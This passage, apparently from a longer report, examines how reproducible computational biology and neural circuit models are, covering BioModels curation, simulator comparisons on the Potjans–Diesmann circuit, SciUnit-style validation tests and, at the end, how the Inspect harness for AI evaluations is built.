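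1. The curator reads the paper and writes its equations in SBML (Systems Biology Markup Language), the field's counterpart to NeuroML. If the authors have supplied an SBML file, the curator compares its equations, parameters and starting concentrations with the paper.
2. The curator picks a main figure and tries to reproduce it with different software from the authors'.
3. The new figure should match the old one. Small differences are acceptable if they leave the paper's conclusion intact.
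4. If the figures don't match, the curator looks for likely misprints and corrects them by trial and error. If that fails too, the curator writes to the authors.
5. Once a figure matches, the curator links the model's parts to standard biological vocabularies and moves the entry to the curated section.

One matching figure was still enough under the rules in 2026, according to *BioModels' model of the year 2024* (Malik Sheriff, Asari and colleagues, 2026).

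The procedure involves guesswork, because papers often omit the starting conditions, the time steps or the simulator's settings. The curator of entry 836 noted setting two parameters, "panic intensity" and "protection", to 0.1 "by trial and error", so a later user can repeat that choice. But Smith and colleagues found that BioModels had kept no log of how curators ran the models or matched the results to the published ones. They call such entries "historically reproduced", meaning that somebody once reproduced the figure but left no working instructions for repeating it.

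SED-ML (Simulation Experiment Description Markup Language), a language for those instructions, appeared only after BioModels had been running for years. It describes which values to change, what simulation to run and which results to collect. About half the curated entries had a SED-ML file, but nobody had systematically tested these files, and almost all contained at least one mistake that stopped them from running. Smith and colleagues repaired them and wrote generic files for the other entries before comparing simulators across the whole collection.

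They also distinguish stronger grades of reproducibility. An entry is "functionally reproducible" if several simulators agree on a standard run, and "end-to-end" reproducible if its instructions recreate the published figure. The highest grade, "data-backed", requires the numbers behind the figure. Authors rarely publish those, so anyone checking a result has to compare curves by eye or estimate values from pixel positions. Similarly, an AI tester who has only a company's average score, without the *item-level record* (a log of every task, answer and score), cannot tell where two runs diverged.

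Correcting a model can also make it differ from the paper that describes it. Curators of the CellML repository, a similar collection, ran into this problem when they awarded stars for quality. One level required a model to match the paper's description, and the next required it to reproduce the paper's results. Often a model could not do both, because the description contained errors that the curators had to correct to get the published results. They suggested replacing the stars with specific labels, such as "units/dimensions consistent" or "gives same results as referenced publication". That seems wise for any collection, since a single mark of approval would not show which of the two a curator had checked.

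### The survey of 455 models

Tiwari and colleagues used this procedure to measure how often published models can be reproduced. They tested 455 models from papers in 152 journals. All the models used ordinary differential equations with no random element, so a correct description should always give the same curves.

| Outcome | Models | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduced directly from the published description | 233 | 51% |
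| Reproduced after the curator corrected errors | 40 | 9% |
| Reproduced with the authors' help | 13 | 3% |
| Not reproduced | 169 | 37% |

Of the 169 failures, 99 had an identifiable cause. Papers left out parameter values in 52 cases and starting conditions in 44, and gave inconsistent equations in 36. Some papers had more than one of these problems. The curators could not explain the other 70 failures. They tried to contact authors about 90 models, received replies about 27, and could then reproduce 13 of those. Some authors had changed fields, left academia or died.

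The sample was not random, because curators chose models according to funding, collaborations and their own interests. Tiwari and colleagues think the true failure rate is probably higher than 49%, since curators were less likely to select a model that looked hopeless at first sight, and a model needed to reproduce only one figure to pass. Curators' mistakes would inflate the estimate, but the team considers them too rare to change the conclusion, partly because the curators worked full time on this and consulted each other about failures.

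Authors had submitted 66 of the models in SBML themselves, and 29 of those (44%) still could not be reproduced directly. This may be the most useful result for anyone designing a shared library, because it means a standard format evidently doesn't guarantee that a file matches the paper it came with.

These are models of cell chemistry. Nobody seems to have done an equally large survey of brain-circuit models, but the smaller studies are not encouraging. *Challenges in Reproducibility, Replicability, and Comparability of Computational Models and Tools* reports that researchers can rarely rebuild a neuroscience model from its original publication. In *Connectivity Concepts in Neuronal Network Modeling*, Senk, Kriener and colleagues (2021) examined 42 network models from ModelDB and Open Source Brain and judged more than a third of the papers' descriptions of the connections to be ambiguous.

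Their main example is the phrase "connected randomly with connection probability *p*". In Brette and colleagues' network of 4,000 neurons, where *p* is 2%, this could mean that every neuron receives exactly 80 connections, or that the program decides each possible connection separately, so the number varies between neurons, typically from about 71 to 89. Senk and colleagues show that such choices can matter. They simulated a larger network twice with the same total number of connections. Every neuron received the same number in the first version and sent out the same number in the second. The average firing rate over time was similar in both, but individual neurons fired at similar rates in the first version and at widely different rates in the second.

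### Attempts to catch errors earlier

Tiwari and colleagues propose a scorecard for authors, referees and editors to use before publication. Although they score it out of eight, it lists nine questions:

- Does the paper give the equations?
- Does it list the parameters and starting levels?
- Does it describe the simulation conditions for each figure?
- Is the code public?
- Is the code in a valid standard format?
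- Is it in an open database?
- Does its documentation identify every variable clearly?
- Do annotations link its parts to standard vocabularies?
- Are the numerical results public?

The recommended minimum score is four. The questions address the most common causes of failure in the survey, but none of them covers whether anyone else has run the model and got the published result. A high score therefore makes a model easier to check but doesn't replace the check. The 66 SBML submissions could have earned points for shared code, a standard format and deposit in a database, yet 29 of those models failed.

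Some journals have tried checking reproducibility themselves. In 2020, *PLOS Computational Biology* began a pilot in which authors could opt to have an extra referee assess whether their results were reproducible. In *Improving reproducibility in computational biology research*, Papin, Mac Gabhann and colleagues (2020) hoped to learn how many authors would want this, what information a referee needs and why studies fail. There appears to be no published count of how many papers passed, so the pilot shows that a journal was willing to try the idea, but not that the idea worked. The journal *ReScience* has a more demanding process, in which referees test the code as well as read the manuscript. However, it publishes new implementations of existing models, so its checks come after the original paper.

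ModelDB lets authors upload their code privately and send the journal a password so that referees can run it. Referees still need time to do so, and *Credibility, Replicability, and Reproducibility in Simulation for Biomedicine and Clinical Applications* describes independent review of models as difficult and time-consuming. It also mentions that some grants now pay consultants to do these reviews.

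Journals may have had more success in persuading authors to share their code. Senk and colleagues found that seven of the 42 models in their sample came from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, more than they expected from one journal. They suggest this may be because the journal recommends depositing code in a repository.

For BioModels' 2024 prize, a jury of five experts assessed 30 submissions on merit, novelty and agreement with experimental data. Independent curators then checked whether the models supported by at least three jurors were reproducible and reusable. Malik Sheriff and colleagues report that no submission received top marks from every juror. Keeping the two stages separate makes sense because experts can disagree about whether a model is good even when a curator can determine whether it runs.

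### Who reviews the language

NeuroML has its own form of peer review, for the standard rather than the circuits written in it. According to Sinha and colleagues, an elected Editorial Board maintains the language and its main software, and an independent Scientific Committee oversees the board. The board decides which kinds of neurons, channels and synapses the standard should include. Researchers who define a new kind in LEMS can submit it to the board if others may want it. Development and discussion are public, and anyone may propose changes.

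The core software also includes 27 automatic tests of NeuroML files. One checks that a neuron has only one segment without a parent, because all the others should branch from another segment. Another checks that a population's stated size matches the number of neurons in the file.

Two outside bodies have endorsed NeuroML. The International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility (INCF) promotes standards for sharing neuroscience data and models. COMBINE, the Computational Modeling in Biology Network, coordinates standards across computational biology, including SBML. NeuroML's developers participate in both, which helps them keep it compatible with related formats. But endorsing the format doesn't show that a particular circuit is correct, just as approving a file format for AI evaluations wouldn't show that a particular evaluation measures what it should.

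### Who pays for curation and upkeep

Tiwari and colleagues needed about a week per model on average, so 455 models took nearly nine years of one person's work. At the same rate, a single curator would need about 37 years to check everything in ModelDB. The 455 models were relatively simple, and the curators reproduced only one figure from each. The time required helps explain why ModelDB's staff do only a test run and why Open Source Brain relies on contributors and automatic tests.

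Public research funding has kept ModelDB going. McDougal and colleagues acknowledge grants from the National Library of Medicine and the National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders, both part of the US National Institutes of Health. RRID's *ModelDB*, an entry in a registry of research resources, also lists the US institutes for cancer, mental health and neurological disorders as funders. Having several funders may protect a collection if one withdraws, but none of these institutes exists mainly to maintain software.

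Plesser and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness. Researchers typically replace their computers every five years, but NEURON and NEST have been in use for about 30 years. Circuit models can now also stay relevant for more than a decade, and someone has to help new users and adapt the code as simulators change. In their view, funders have not fully accepted that such software needs long-term support, as other scientific infrastructure does.

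### Whether sharing led to reuse

Researchers reuse small components. By August 2016, one ModelDB file describing a potassium current had appeared in at least 26 models, whose papers had at least 50 different authors. One user told McDougal and colleagues that existing components had saved "the better part of a year of work". Andrew Davison, one of PyNN's developers, writes in Plesser and colleagues' paper that people reuse NEURON's component files far more than its other code. He attributes this to the files' clear interface, which lets a user insert a channel without studying the program it came from.

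Researchers reuse whole circuits much less often. Plesser and colleagues describe a rare exception, a model of 77,000 neurons in sensory cortex by Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann. Work on it began in 2006, and a single doctoral student built most of it. The model has four layers, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory population, and a table of 64 probabilities sets the connections within and between these eight populations. All the neurons follow the same simple equations, because the aim was to learn how the wiring shapes the activity.

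By March 2024, 233 peer-reviewed papers had cited the circuit and 52 studies had used it as a building block. One group joined two copies to study how attention changes the response of the visual cortex. Another found that replacing the identical neurons with several realistic types changed the network's spontaneous activity significantly, while replacing them with neurons that fire partly at random did not. A third modeled all the vision-related areas in one hemisphere of a macaque's cortex, using an adapted version of the circuit for each. Theorists have also used the circuit to test simplified equations, and hardware designers have used it to compare the speed of their simulators.

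Several of these researchers met in Aachen in April 2024 to discuss why the circuit had succeeded. Antonio Roque, whose laboratory made the versions with different neurons, credited its thorough documentation and said that small groups could not have reconstructed the anatomy themselves. People with different questions could also start from the same circuit, because the local wiring of the cortex is similar across mammals and across areas with different functions.

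The model was a convenient size for hardware designers because it is about the smallest network that can give each neuron most of its natural local connections at a realistic density, yet it runs on a modern laptop. An early comparison of two simulators provided simple measures of speed and energy use and a standard way to check the output. Later teams could copy that method without worrying whether referees would accept it.

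The creators also kept releasing the circuit in new forms. The paper appeared online in December 2012, followed by code for NEST in June 2014 and a PyNN version in July. The circuit appeared on Open Source Brain in December 2017. In the Bernstein Network interview *Ten years of PD14* (2025), Diesmann attributes much of the circuit's success to two decades of European Union support for technology projects. One of those projects adopted the circuit as a demonstration for its new hardware, which gave engineers a reason to use the circuit.

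These explanations are plausible, but they come from people who built the circuit or worked with it successfully. Nobody at the workshop compared it with equally well-documented circuits that other researchers ignored, so it is hard to know which factors mattered most. The circuit's popularity also does not show that it models the brain accurately. Critics point out that its slow rhythms are much weaker than those of real cortex and that it has only one type of inhibitory neuron. Its users have studied some of these faults and found that several disappear when the circuit is part of a larger network.

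Most circuits have had no such following. Plesser and colleagues' estimate that about half of shared network models are still in general-purpose languages comes from Senk and colleagues' sample of 42. More than a third of those used MATLAB, which many laboratories already have for analysing experimental data. Almost 80% contained custom code for connecting the neurons, even though simulators often have built-in commands for this. The sample is small and goes back to 1996. About half of its networks represent neurons by a continuous firing rate instead of individual spikes, so a specialised simulator may have been less necessary. Still, 80% of the code came from ModelDB, which never required contributors to rewrite their programs.

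Davison's main complaint is that most shared "models" mix code for building the circuit, running the experiment, analysing the data and plotting the results. Someone who wants to reuse the circuit needs only the code that builds it and perhaps some of the code that runs the experiment, and has to work out how to separate the parts in each program. Even the current code for the Potjans–Diesmann circuit combines the circuit with the simulation experiment, although each has its own parameter file.

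He proposes a library of standard interfaces that list what a circuit can do, such as receive random spikes or produce spikes. An experiment would use the circuit only through these interfaces, so it could run on any circuit with the right capabilities. Programmers would need to write the interfaces only once for all circuits in NeuroML. The same problem can occur in AI testing if a laboratory publishes an evaluation with its tasks, scaffold, scoring and charts in one program. Another laboratory would then have to separate the tasks from the rest of the program before it could run them on a different AI system.

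## Checking that different simulators give the same result

A correct simulator can fail a test that requires identical spikes, because a network amplifies tiny numerical differences, as Davison and colleagues saw with NEURON and NEST. Anyone comparing simulators therefore needs a definition of agreement that allows for such differences but still reveals mistakes.

One way around the problem is to test a single neuron, so that errors can't spread through a network. In *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) fed random input to one neuron on NEST and on SpiNNaker and compared its spikes with a nearly exact solution. NEST's spikes came slightly late because its ordinary mode rounds every spike up to the next time step. SpiNNaker's came slightly early, probably because it stores numbers less precisely and calculates the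 synapse and the neuron separately. Both were very accurate with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. With steps of 1 millisecond, NEST was more accurate when the neuron fired slowly, and SpiNNaker was more accurate when it fired fast.

That test covers the neuron's equation but not the wiring, the delays or the exchange of spikes between processors. To check those, the team had to run a whole network and compare its statistics.

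### NEST and SpiNNaker on the same circuit

They chose the Potjans–Diesmann circuit, which has eight populations of neurons, and wrote a PyNN version that could run on both NEST and SpiNNaker. The reference was NEST in a high-precision mode that calculates when each spike occurs between time steps instead of rounding its time to a step. They compared this with NEST's ordinary mode and SpiNNaker, both using steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Each run covered 10 seconds of activity, and they discarded the first second because the network was still settling from its artificial starting state.

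From the other nine seconds they calculated three quantities for each population:

- The firing rate of every neuron.
- The irregularity of every neuron's spikes, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between them divided by the mean interval. A neuron that fires like a clock scores 0, and one that fires completely at random scores about 1.
- The correlation between pairs of neurons. The team took 200 neurons from each population, counted their spikes in windows of 2 milliseconds, and measured how far the counts of each of the 19,900 pairs rose and fell together.

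They chose these measures because cortical activity is known to be irregular and only weakly synchronized, and a simulator that didn't reproduce both properties would be useless for studying this circuit. Other circuits might need different measures.

Each quantity gives a distribution, such as the share of neurons firing at each rate. To put a number on the difference between two distributions, the team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

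$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here *P_i* is the share of the reference distribution that falls in bin *i*, and *Q_i* is the share for the simulator being tested. Suppose that in the reference run 50% of neurons fire slowly, 30% at a medium rate and 20% fast, and that the tested simulator gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The divergence is

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.2} \approx 0.112 - 0.086 + 0 \approx 0.025$$

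Identical distributions would give 0. A simulator that swapped the slow and fast shares (20%, 30% and 50%) would score about 0.27.

The formula doesn't show whether 0.025 is small enough, so the team ran the reference simulator three times with different random seeds and calculated the divergences between those runs. Changing the seed changed the wiring, the starting voltages and the background input. If changing the seed moves the distributions as far as changing the simulator does, the choice of simulator hardly matters for these statistics.

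In their chart, the divergences for SpiNNaker and for ordinary NEST are about as large as those from a new seed alone, for all three quantities. They reasonably ran no significance tests, because they already knew the methods differed and only needed to know by how much.

The result is good evidence that SpiNNaker's coarse arithmetic does little harm here. SpiNNaker stores a typical connection strength of 0.0878 nanoamps as 0.0869 or 0.0859, depending on the population, and the lower value is about 2% too weak. But each simulator had its own random wiring, so the comparison could not have detected an effect smaller than the variation between seeds. Using the same wiring in every simulator, which PyNN makes possible, would have made the comparison more sensitive.

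*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review of simulations of this circuit, describes two more gaps in the check that later work found. A ten-second run is long enough for the correlations to reveal badly corrupted activity, but the pattern of correlations specific to this circuit appears only in much longer runs. The correlations also stay the same if every connection strength is replaced by the average for its group, so a simulator that ignored the variation in strengths could pass the check.

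### What the comparison cost in time and energy

NEST, on a cluster of conventional computers, took at best about three seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, and SpiNNaker took 20 seconds.

SpiNNaker's designers had planned for steps of 1 millisecond and about 1,000 inputs per neuron. A SpiNNaker processor has 200,000 clock cycles per millisecond, and van Albada and colleagues estimate that under those conditions it would spend about 20,000 of them on updating neurons and 180,000 on incoming spikes. The cortical circuit needs steps a tenth as long and has about 10,000 inputs per neuron, so there are ten times as many updates and ten times as many incoming spikes. Each simulated millisecond therefore takes 2 million cycles, a tenfold slowdown. Other overheads doubled this to twentyfold, and running any faster would have lost spikes.

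The team measured energy per synaptic event, meaning one spike arriving at one synapse. SpiNNaker drew 277 watts for 200 seconds, or 5.9 microjoules per event. NEST's most energy-efficient configuration used 5.8 microjoules per event and took 4.6 seconds per simulated second. Earlier tests of SpiNNaker, on networks closer to those it was designed for, had given between 0.02 and 0.11 microjoules per event. SpiNNaker lost its expected advantage when it had to simulate a realistic circuit with equal accuracy.

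### SED-ML, a language for the experiment

Models of cell chemistry usually contain no randomness, so a checker can compare two simulators' curves number by number. The difficulty in that field was an earlier step, giving both simulators the same instructions.

An SBML file contains a model's reactions, rates and starting amounts, but not how long to simulate it, which values the researchers changed for a particular figure, or what they plotted. Suppose a figure shows a protein's level for 100 minutes after a doubled dose of a drug. Two people with the same SBML file could easily get different curves, one by simulating only 100 seconds and the other by not doubling the dose.

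SED-ML records the missing steps. A file for that figure would specify the model to load, the change to the dose, the length of the simulation (100 minutes), the numerical method, the number of output points, and the protein to plot. None of this refers to a particular simulator, so each simulator needs an adapter, as with PyNN. Researchers can pack the SBML and SED-ML files into a single archive, called an OMEX file, so that the model and its instructions stay together.

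People rarely produce these files in their normal work, which is the weak point of this approach. Smith and colleagues explain that when someone changes a value in COPASI, a simulator with a graphical interface, and exports the experiment, they get a new model with the changed value but no record of the change. In Tellurium, which people control through Python, a repeated run is usually a loop in the user's own script, which is hard to convert to SED-ML. With either tool, a researcher has to describe the experiment a second time for other people to use.

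### Five simulators and 1,055 models

The BioModels study of December 2025 shows what happens to such files when nobody runs them. Smith and colleagues copied the collection's 1,073 curated entries in June 2024 and kept the 1,055 that consist of ordinary differential equations. They ran these on five simulators: COPASI, Tellurium, VCell, PySCeS and Amici.

At first almost every run failed. COPASI exports an experiment without having the eventual name of the accompanying model file, so it writes "model.xml", and BioModels had no file of that name. Every existing SED-ML file had this error except five that someone had written by hand. A curator who had tried to run one of the faulty files would have noticed. The team wrote software to insert the right names, reran everything, and found hundreds of further problems in all four parts of the arrangement.

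| Where the fault lay | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Models | Unused parameters set to infinity; invalid code for displaying the model's diagram |
| Experiment files | References to parts that the model did not contain; duplicate entries; requests for millions of data points, which could occupy a simulator for hours |
| Adapters | Wrong values in repeated runs nested inside other repeated runs; some variables missing from the output |
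| Simulators | COPASI mishandled reactions with parentheses in their names; VCell could not import models that used its reserved words as names |

One of the simulator faults was hard to find because two programs had a setting with the same name and the same value. In the first entry in BioModels, Tellurium calculated that several concentrations fell below zero, which is impossible, while COPASI gave sensible curves. Both had an "absolute tolerance", the error allowed in each quantity, of 10⁻¹². But COPASI multiplied it by each quantity's starting value, and Tellurium did not. An error of 10⁻¹² is negligible for a quantity near 1 but far too large for one near 10⁻¹². The team added the scaling to SED-ML's vocabulary for numerical settings, and Tellurium's developers made scaling the default.

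The team found no experiment to recover for 579 entries, so it wrote a generic one that runs the model for ten units of time and records every variable. The other 476 had instructions left over from curation, in SED-ML or in old COPASI files that the current version could still open.

After the repairs, Tellurium ran 1,036 of the models, COPASI 1,032, VCell 893, Amici 758 and PySCeS 711. Two sets of results counted as a match if every number agreed to within 0.01%, plus an allowance scaled to the variable's range. Results from at least two simulators matched for 932 models, or 88%.

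Smith and colleagues place the entries on their four levels of reproducibility, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Historical: a curator once reproduced a figure | Every curated entry, before the study began |
| Functional: several simulators agree on a standard run | 546 of the 578 generic experiments that ran on at least two simulators |
| End-to-end: the instructions recreate the published figure | 386 of the 453 curated experiments that ran on at least two |
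| Data-backed: the original numbers are available for comparison | Not attempted |

The end-to-end number is somewhat generous because it includes experiments on which simulators matched each other but which haven't all been compared with the published figure. The team expects most of them to match. A model also counts toward the 88% if only two simulators agree, even if the other three give different results.

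Disagreements are harder to diagnose than crashes because they produce no error message. Of the comparisons between pairs of simulators, 6,016 matched and 1,624 did not. In 378 of the mismatches, the difference was no more than ten times the permitted limit, so a slightly looser rule might have accepted some of them. The team also looked at the 21 models that ran on all five simulators but never matched. In 13 of these, all five sets of curves looked the same to the eye. Many of the 21 oscillate rapidly, so a slight shift in timing produces a large numerical difference at any given moment. Spikes cause the same difficulty in brain circuits. In another model, Amici and VCell gave one answer and COPASI and Tellurium gave another, so a majority vote cannot settle which pair is right.

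Much of the improvement came from people outside the original team. An early draft of the paper reported far lower success rates for every simulator except Tellurium, which the team knew best. After the team circulated the draft, other groups fixed their simulators and adapters. Developers had also corrected their programs after Frank Bergmann and Herbert Sauro published a comparison of simulators in 2008, using the 150 models then in BioModels. That comparison led developers to argue about what some parts of SBML meant, but the comparison software stopped working after 2011.

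### Declared gaps and automatic re-testing

Of the 845 runs that failed, 174 failed through no one's mistake, because the simulator didn't support a feature of SBML that the model used. Amici, for example, doesn't support events that take effect after a delay, which 56 of the models use.

The SBML Test Suite, which dates from 2003, gives developers a way to declare such gaps. It is a shared set of small tests, each checking one aspect of the SBML standard and labeled with the features it uses. If a simulator lacks a feature, its developer marks the tests that use it as unsupported so that they don't count as wrong answers. Developers can publish their results in a public database but don't have to.

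Declaring which features a simulator supports is only useful if the simulator also rejects models that need other features. Seven BioModels entries use equations in which the rate of change depends on the state at an earlier time. None of the five simulators supports these equations, yet COPASI and PySCeS produced output for them. The two outputs disagreed, which revealed the problem, but a user running only one of the programs would have seen a plausible curve and no warning.

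Results that once agreed across simulators can also diverge later, because simulators, programming languages and operating systems keep changing. Open Source Brain guards against this by running automatic tests after every change to a circuit's code. The tests use the OSB Model Validation framework (OMV), which, despite its name, performs verification rather than validation. OMV can also compare a circuit's behaviour across versions of a simulator, and Plesser and colleagues mention using it to check that the Potjans–Diesmann circuit still behaves identically on new releases of NEST.

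Regular testing matters because it may be impossible to run old simulator versions later. Senk and colleagues report in their 2025 review that NEST versions only a few years old are difficult to run on recent computers, although NEST's developers took great care to follow programming standards.

### A race with a fixed correctness check

The NEST–SpiNNaker comparison gave other developers a correctness check and two numbers to improve on. A fast result means little without the check, because a simulator can save time by calculating less accurately. Within five years, simulations of the circuit went from 20 times slower than real time on SpiNNaker to 20 times faster than real time on a purpose-built machine.

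| Year | Simulator | Seconds of computing per simulated second | Microjoules per synaptic event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 5.9 |
| 2018 | NEST on a cluster, most economical setting | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 2018 | GeNN on one graphics processor | about 2 | 0.47 (estimate) |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.63 |
| 2021 | GeNN on a newer graphics processor | 0.7 | not reported |
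| 2022 | NEST on two computers | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx | 0.05 | 0.048 |

Most of these figures come from the 2025 review. It lists 4.4 microjoules for SpiNNaker's first run, but the original paper gives 5.9 for that run and 4.4 for NEST without its network switch.

GeNN generates simulation code for graphics processors. Knight and Nowotny (2018), in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, tested it within months of the NEST–SpiNNaker paper, using the same three quantities, smoothing of the distributions and type of reference run. GeNN's divergences were again about as large as those from changing the seed. The field shares its code, but the earlier paper had no table of its divergences, so Knight and Nowotny had to estimate SpiNNaker's values from a chart to compare them with GeNN's.

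SpiNNaker's improvement shows how a poor score on a shared test can guide later work. In *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) traced the slowness mainly to the number of spikes arriving at each processor, which had to handle them all and also update its neurons. They assigned these two jobs to separate processors, divided the incoming spikes among several processors, and ran the simulation in real time on the same type of chip.

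The new version keeps to real time by discarding any spikes that a processor has not handled by the end of a step. It processed 0.76% fewer synaptic events than a NEST run when the circuit's background input came as random spikes, and 2.98% fewer when the input was a steady current. The NEST run used random spikes, so part of the larger gap may reflect the change of input. With random spikes, the distributions of rate, irregularity and correlation still matched NEST's well. Losing 0.76% of events evidently doesn't disturb this circuit's overall statistics, but the check could not show whether the loss would matter in a study that depends on individual spikes.

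The fastest entries use chips whose circuits engineers can rewire for a particular task. In *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues (2022) ran the circuit at four times real time on the INC-3000, a machine with 432 such chips. Using more complicated neurons slowed it by only a few percent, because the main limit was the delay in sending messages between chips. The neuroAIx machine has only 35 chips, and its designers developed the connections between them specifically for networks of this kind.

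NEST and GeNN improved partly because of the shared test, but also because of newer processors and changes that their developers would have made anyway. Senk and colleagues do not try to separate these effects in their review. The entries are also not perfectly comparable, because teams differed in the background input, the starting state, the length of the run and whether they recorded spikes while timing it. The review proposes a standard procedure for future runs. It leaves out BrainScaleS because only a reduced version of the network fits on that machine, which imitates each neuron with its own electronic circuit and runs 10,000 times faster than real time.

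Most teams also wrote their own version of the circuit by hand instead of using the PyNN script. This was laborious and error-prone, and the reviewers would like a common language to replace it. But because the programs were largely separate, their agreement is stronger evidence. For this race, at least, a common definition of a correct result mattered more than common code.

### When every simulator agrees on a wrong circuit

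All these programs give consistent results for the Potjans–Diesmann equations, but a faithful simulator also reproduces the circuit's faults. Plesser and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit has weak slow rhythms and may be less sensitive to a single spike than a real brain network is. If a programming error made the activity more lifelike, it would still count as a deviation from the reference run.

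Comparing the output with biology requires different evidence, namely laboratory measurements. Smith and colleagues suggest that BioModels could eventually store the original measurements beside each model, with instructions for comparing the two. Someone would first have to obtain the measurements and convert them to a standard format.

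## Writing a test once for many systems

Researchers can use one test to compare many circuit models with laboratory measurements, much as AI testers give one evaluation to many AI systems. *Collaborative infrastructure for test-driven scientific model validation* (2014) introduced SciUnit, a Python framework for such tests, based on an idea from software engineering. Programmers review each other's code, as scientists review papers, but they also write unit tests, which are small automatic checks that show which parts of a program work. The paper argues that scientists should have similar tests in addition to peer review.

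### What a SciUnit test contains

A SciUnit test contains an *observation*, usually a laboratory measurement, and lists the *capabilities* that a model needs in order to be tested, such as producing spikes. A capability is a set of commands that the model's author agrees to support. The test uses only these commands, so the test's author doesn't need to know the model's equations or which simulator runs the model.

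NeuronUnit, a collection of SciUnit tests for neurons and ion channels, demonstrates this with a toy neuron whose voltage is always −60 millivolts. The observation is a mean resting voltage of −60 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the test requires a capability called `ProducesMembranePotential`. That capability has two commands. One returns a recording of the voltage, and the model's author has to write it because every model produces its voltage differently. The other finds the median of the recording, and all models can share it. SciUnit then works through four steps:

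1. It checks that the model declares the required capability.
2. It uses the commands to get a prediction, here the median voltage.
3. It compares the prediction with the observation and computes a score.
4. It attaches the model, the test, the prediction and the observation to the score.

The score in this case is the distance from the measurement in standard deviations:

$$Z = \frac{\text{predicted voltage} - \text{observed mean}}{\text{observed standard deviation}}$$

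A neuron resting at −53 millivolts would score 2. The toy neuron should score 0, but the tutorial lists its score as 1.0, perhaps because nobody reran the example after changing the numbers.

Step 1 checks only the declaration. If an author's command returned the voltage of a distant branch instead of the cell body, the model would still qualify for the test and get a meaningless score.

Tests of this kind can also compare several versions of one model. In *Reproducing and quantitatively validating a biologically-constrained point-neuron model of CA1 pyramidal cells*, Appukuttan and Davison (2022) took a neuron model that other researchers had built for the simulator Brian and rebuilt it for Brian2 and NEURON. Their tests needed three commands: inject a current, record the voltage and reset the neuron. The versions responded almost identically, with tiny differences in the NEURON version.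 The original code had no SciUnit interface, so they had to test it separately and also write a copy wrapped in that interface. A shared test therefore saves work only after someone has connected each model to it.

Other groups have extended the framework. *HippoUnit* tests detailed models of neurons from the hippocampus, and *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations* describes NetworkUnit, which compares the activity of whole networks. NeuronUnit itself may have stalled. Its code had not changed for almost three years at the time of its catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *scidash / neuronunit*.

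### A shared library of capabilities

Test authors can define capabilities however they like, so a model that works with one author's tests may not work with another's. NeuronUnit's command for recording a voltage is `get_membrane_potential`, while Appukuttan and Davison's is `get_soma_vm`. A model that supports only one of these cannot take a test that requires the other until someone writes a few more lines of code, even though both tests need the same recording.

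Davison's proposed library of standard interfaces, which Plesser and colleagues reported in 2025, would address this. It keeps SciUnit's idea of capabilities but defines them independently of Python. His example is the Potjans–Diesmann circuit, which can receive its background input either as random spikes or as a steady current. An experiment with random spikes would require "Receives-Poisson-Spikes", and one that records the response would require "Produces-Spikes" for each cell type or layer. Listing these separately would be tedious, so Davison suggests the library may need a way to build larger capabilities from smaller ones.

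The same names could label models in databases, so that a researcher could look up every circuit that supports a particular test. The library would need contributors from across the field, because a model of a single channel and a model of the whole brain share few commands.

### The parts of an AI harness

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created Inspect, an open-source harness whose parts do much the same jobs as SciUnit's.

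| Job | SciUnit | Inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define a correct result | The observation | The dataset, which holds the tasks and usually the expected answers |
| Put the system through the test | The test's procedure, such as injecting a current | The solver, which may be a single prompt or a whole scaffold |
| Connect the test to the system | Capabilities that the model's author supports | An adapter for each developer's interface |
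| Contain the system's actions | Not needed | The sandbox, an isolated computer where the AI's commands run |
| Judge the result | The score calculation | The scorer, which may use another AI as a grader |
| Keep a record | Data attached to the score | The log |

The two frameworks assign the work of connecting systems differently. Every SciUnit model needs its own connection, whereas one Inspect adapter can serve all the systems that a developer offers through the same interface. PyNN's adapters save labour in the same way. Inspect comes with adapters for more than 20 providers, and UK AI Security Institute's *Using Models* shows that a tester can switch between them by changing a name. For the flight-booking example, the commands might be:

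```bash
inspect eval flights.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
inspect eval flights.py --model anthropic/claude-sonnet-5-5
```

When a system lacks a feature, PyNN stops with an error, but Inspect sometimes drops the unsupported setting and continues. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random an AI's wording is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* explains that Anthropic's interface has rejected temperature settings since a version dated October 2026, so Inspect leaves them out and logs a warning. A tester who sets the same temperature for several systems may therefore be controlling it in only some of them.

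Inspect can also run complete agent programs. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* describes an add-on that runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, or OpenAI's, Codex CLI, in the sandbox and routes the agent's requests through Inspect to the AI under test. Meridian Labs says the add-on downloads the current stable version of Codex CLI by default, so two laboratories that run the same evaluation a month apart may use different versions unless they specify one.

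A test for agents has to specify which capabilities they may use, as well as which they must have. Web search, for example, runs on the developer's servers, so an agent could use it to reach the internet even if the tester had cut off the sandbox's connection. The UK AI Security Institute therefore made Inspect withhold web search from these agents unless the evaluation explicitly allows it.

Other harnesses divide the work differently. The lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, can score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities an AI assigns to the options. HELM, from Stanford University, runs a common set of scenarios and reports several measures besides accuracy. EvalScope's *External Agent Bridge Mode* describes a harness that translates between agent programs and AI interfaces, which lets programs such as Claude Code run on another developer's AI.

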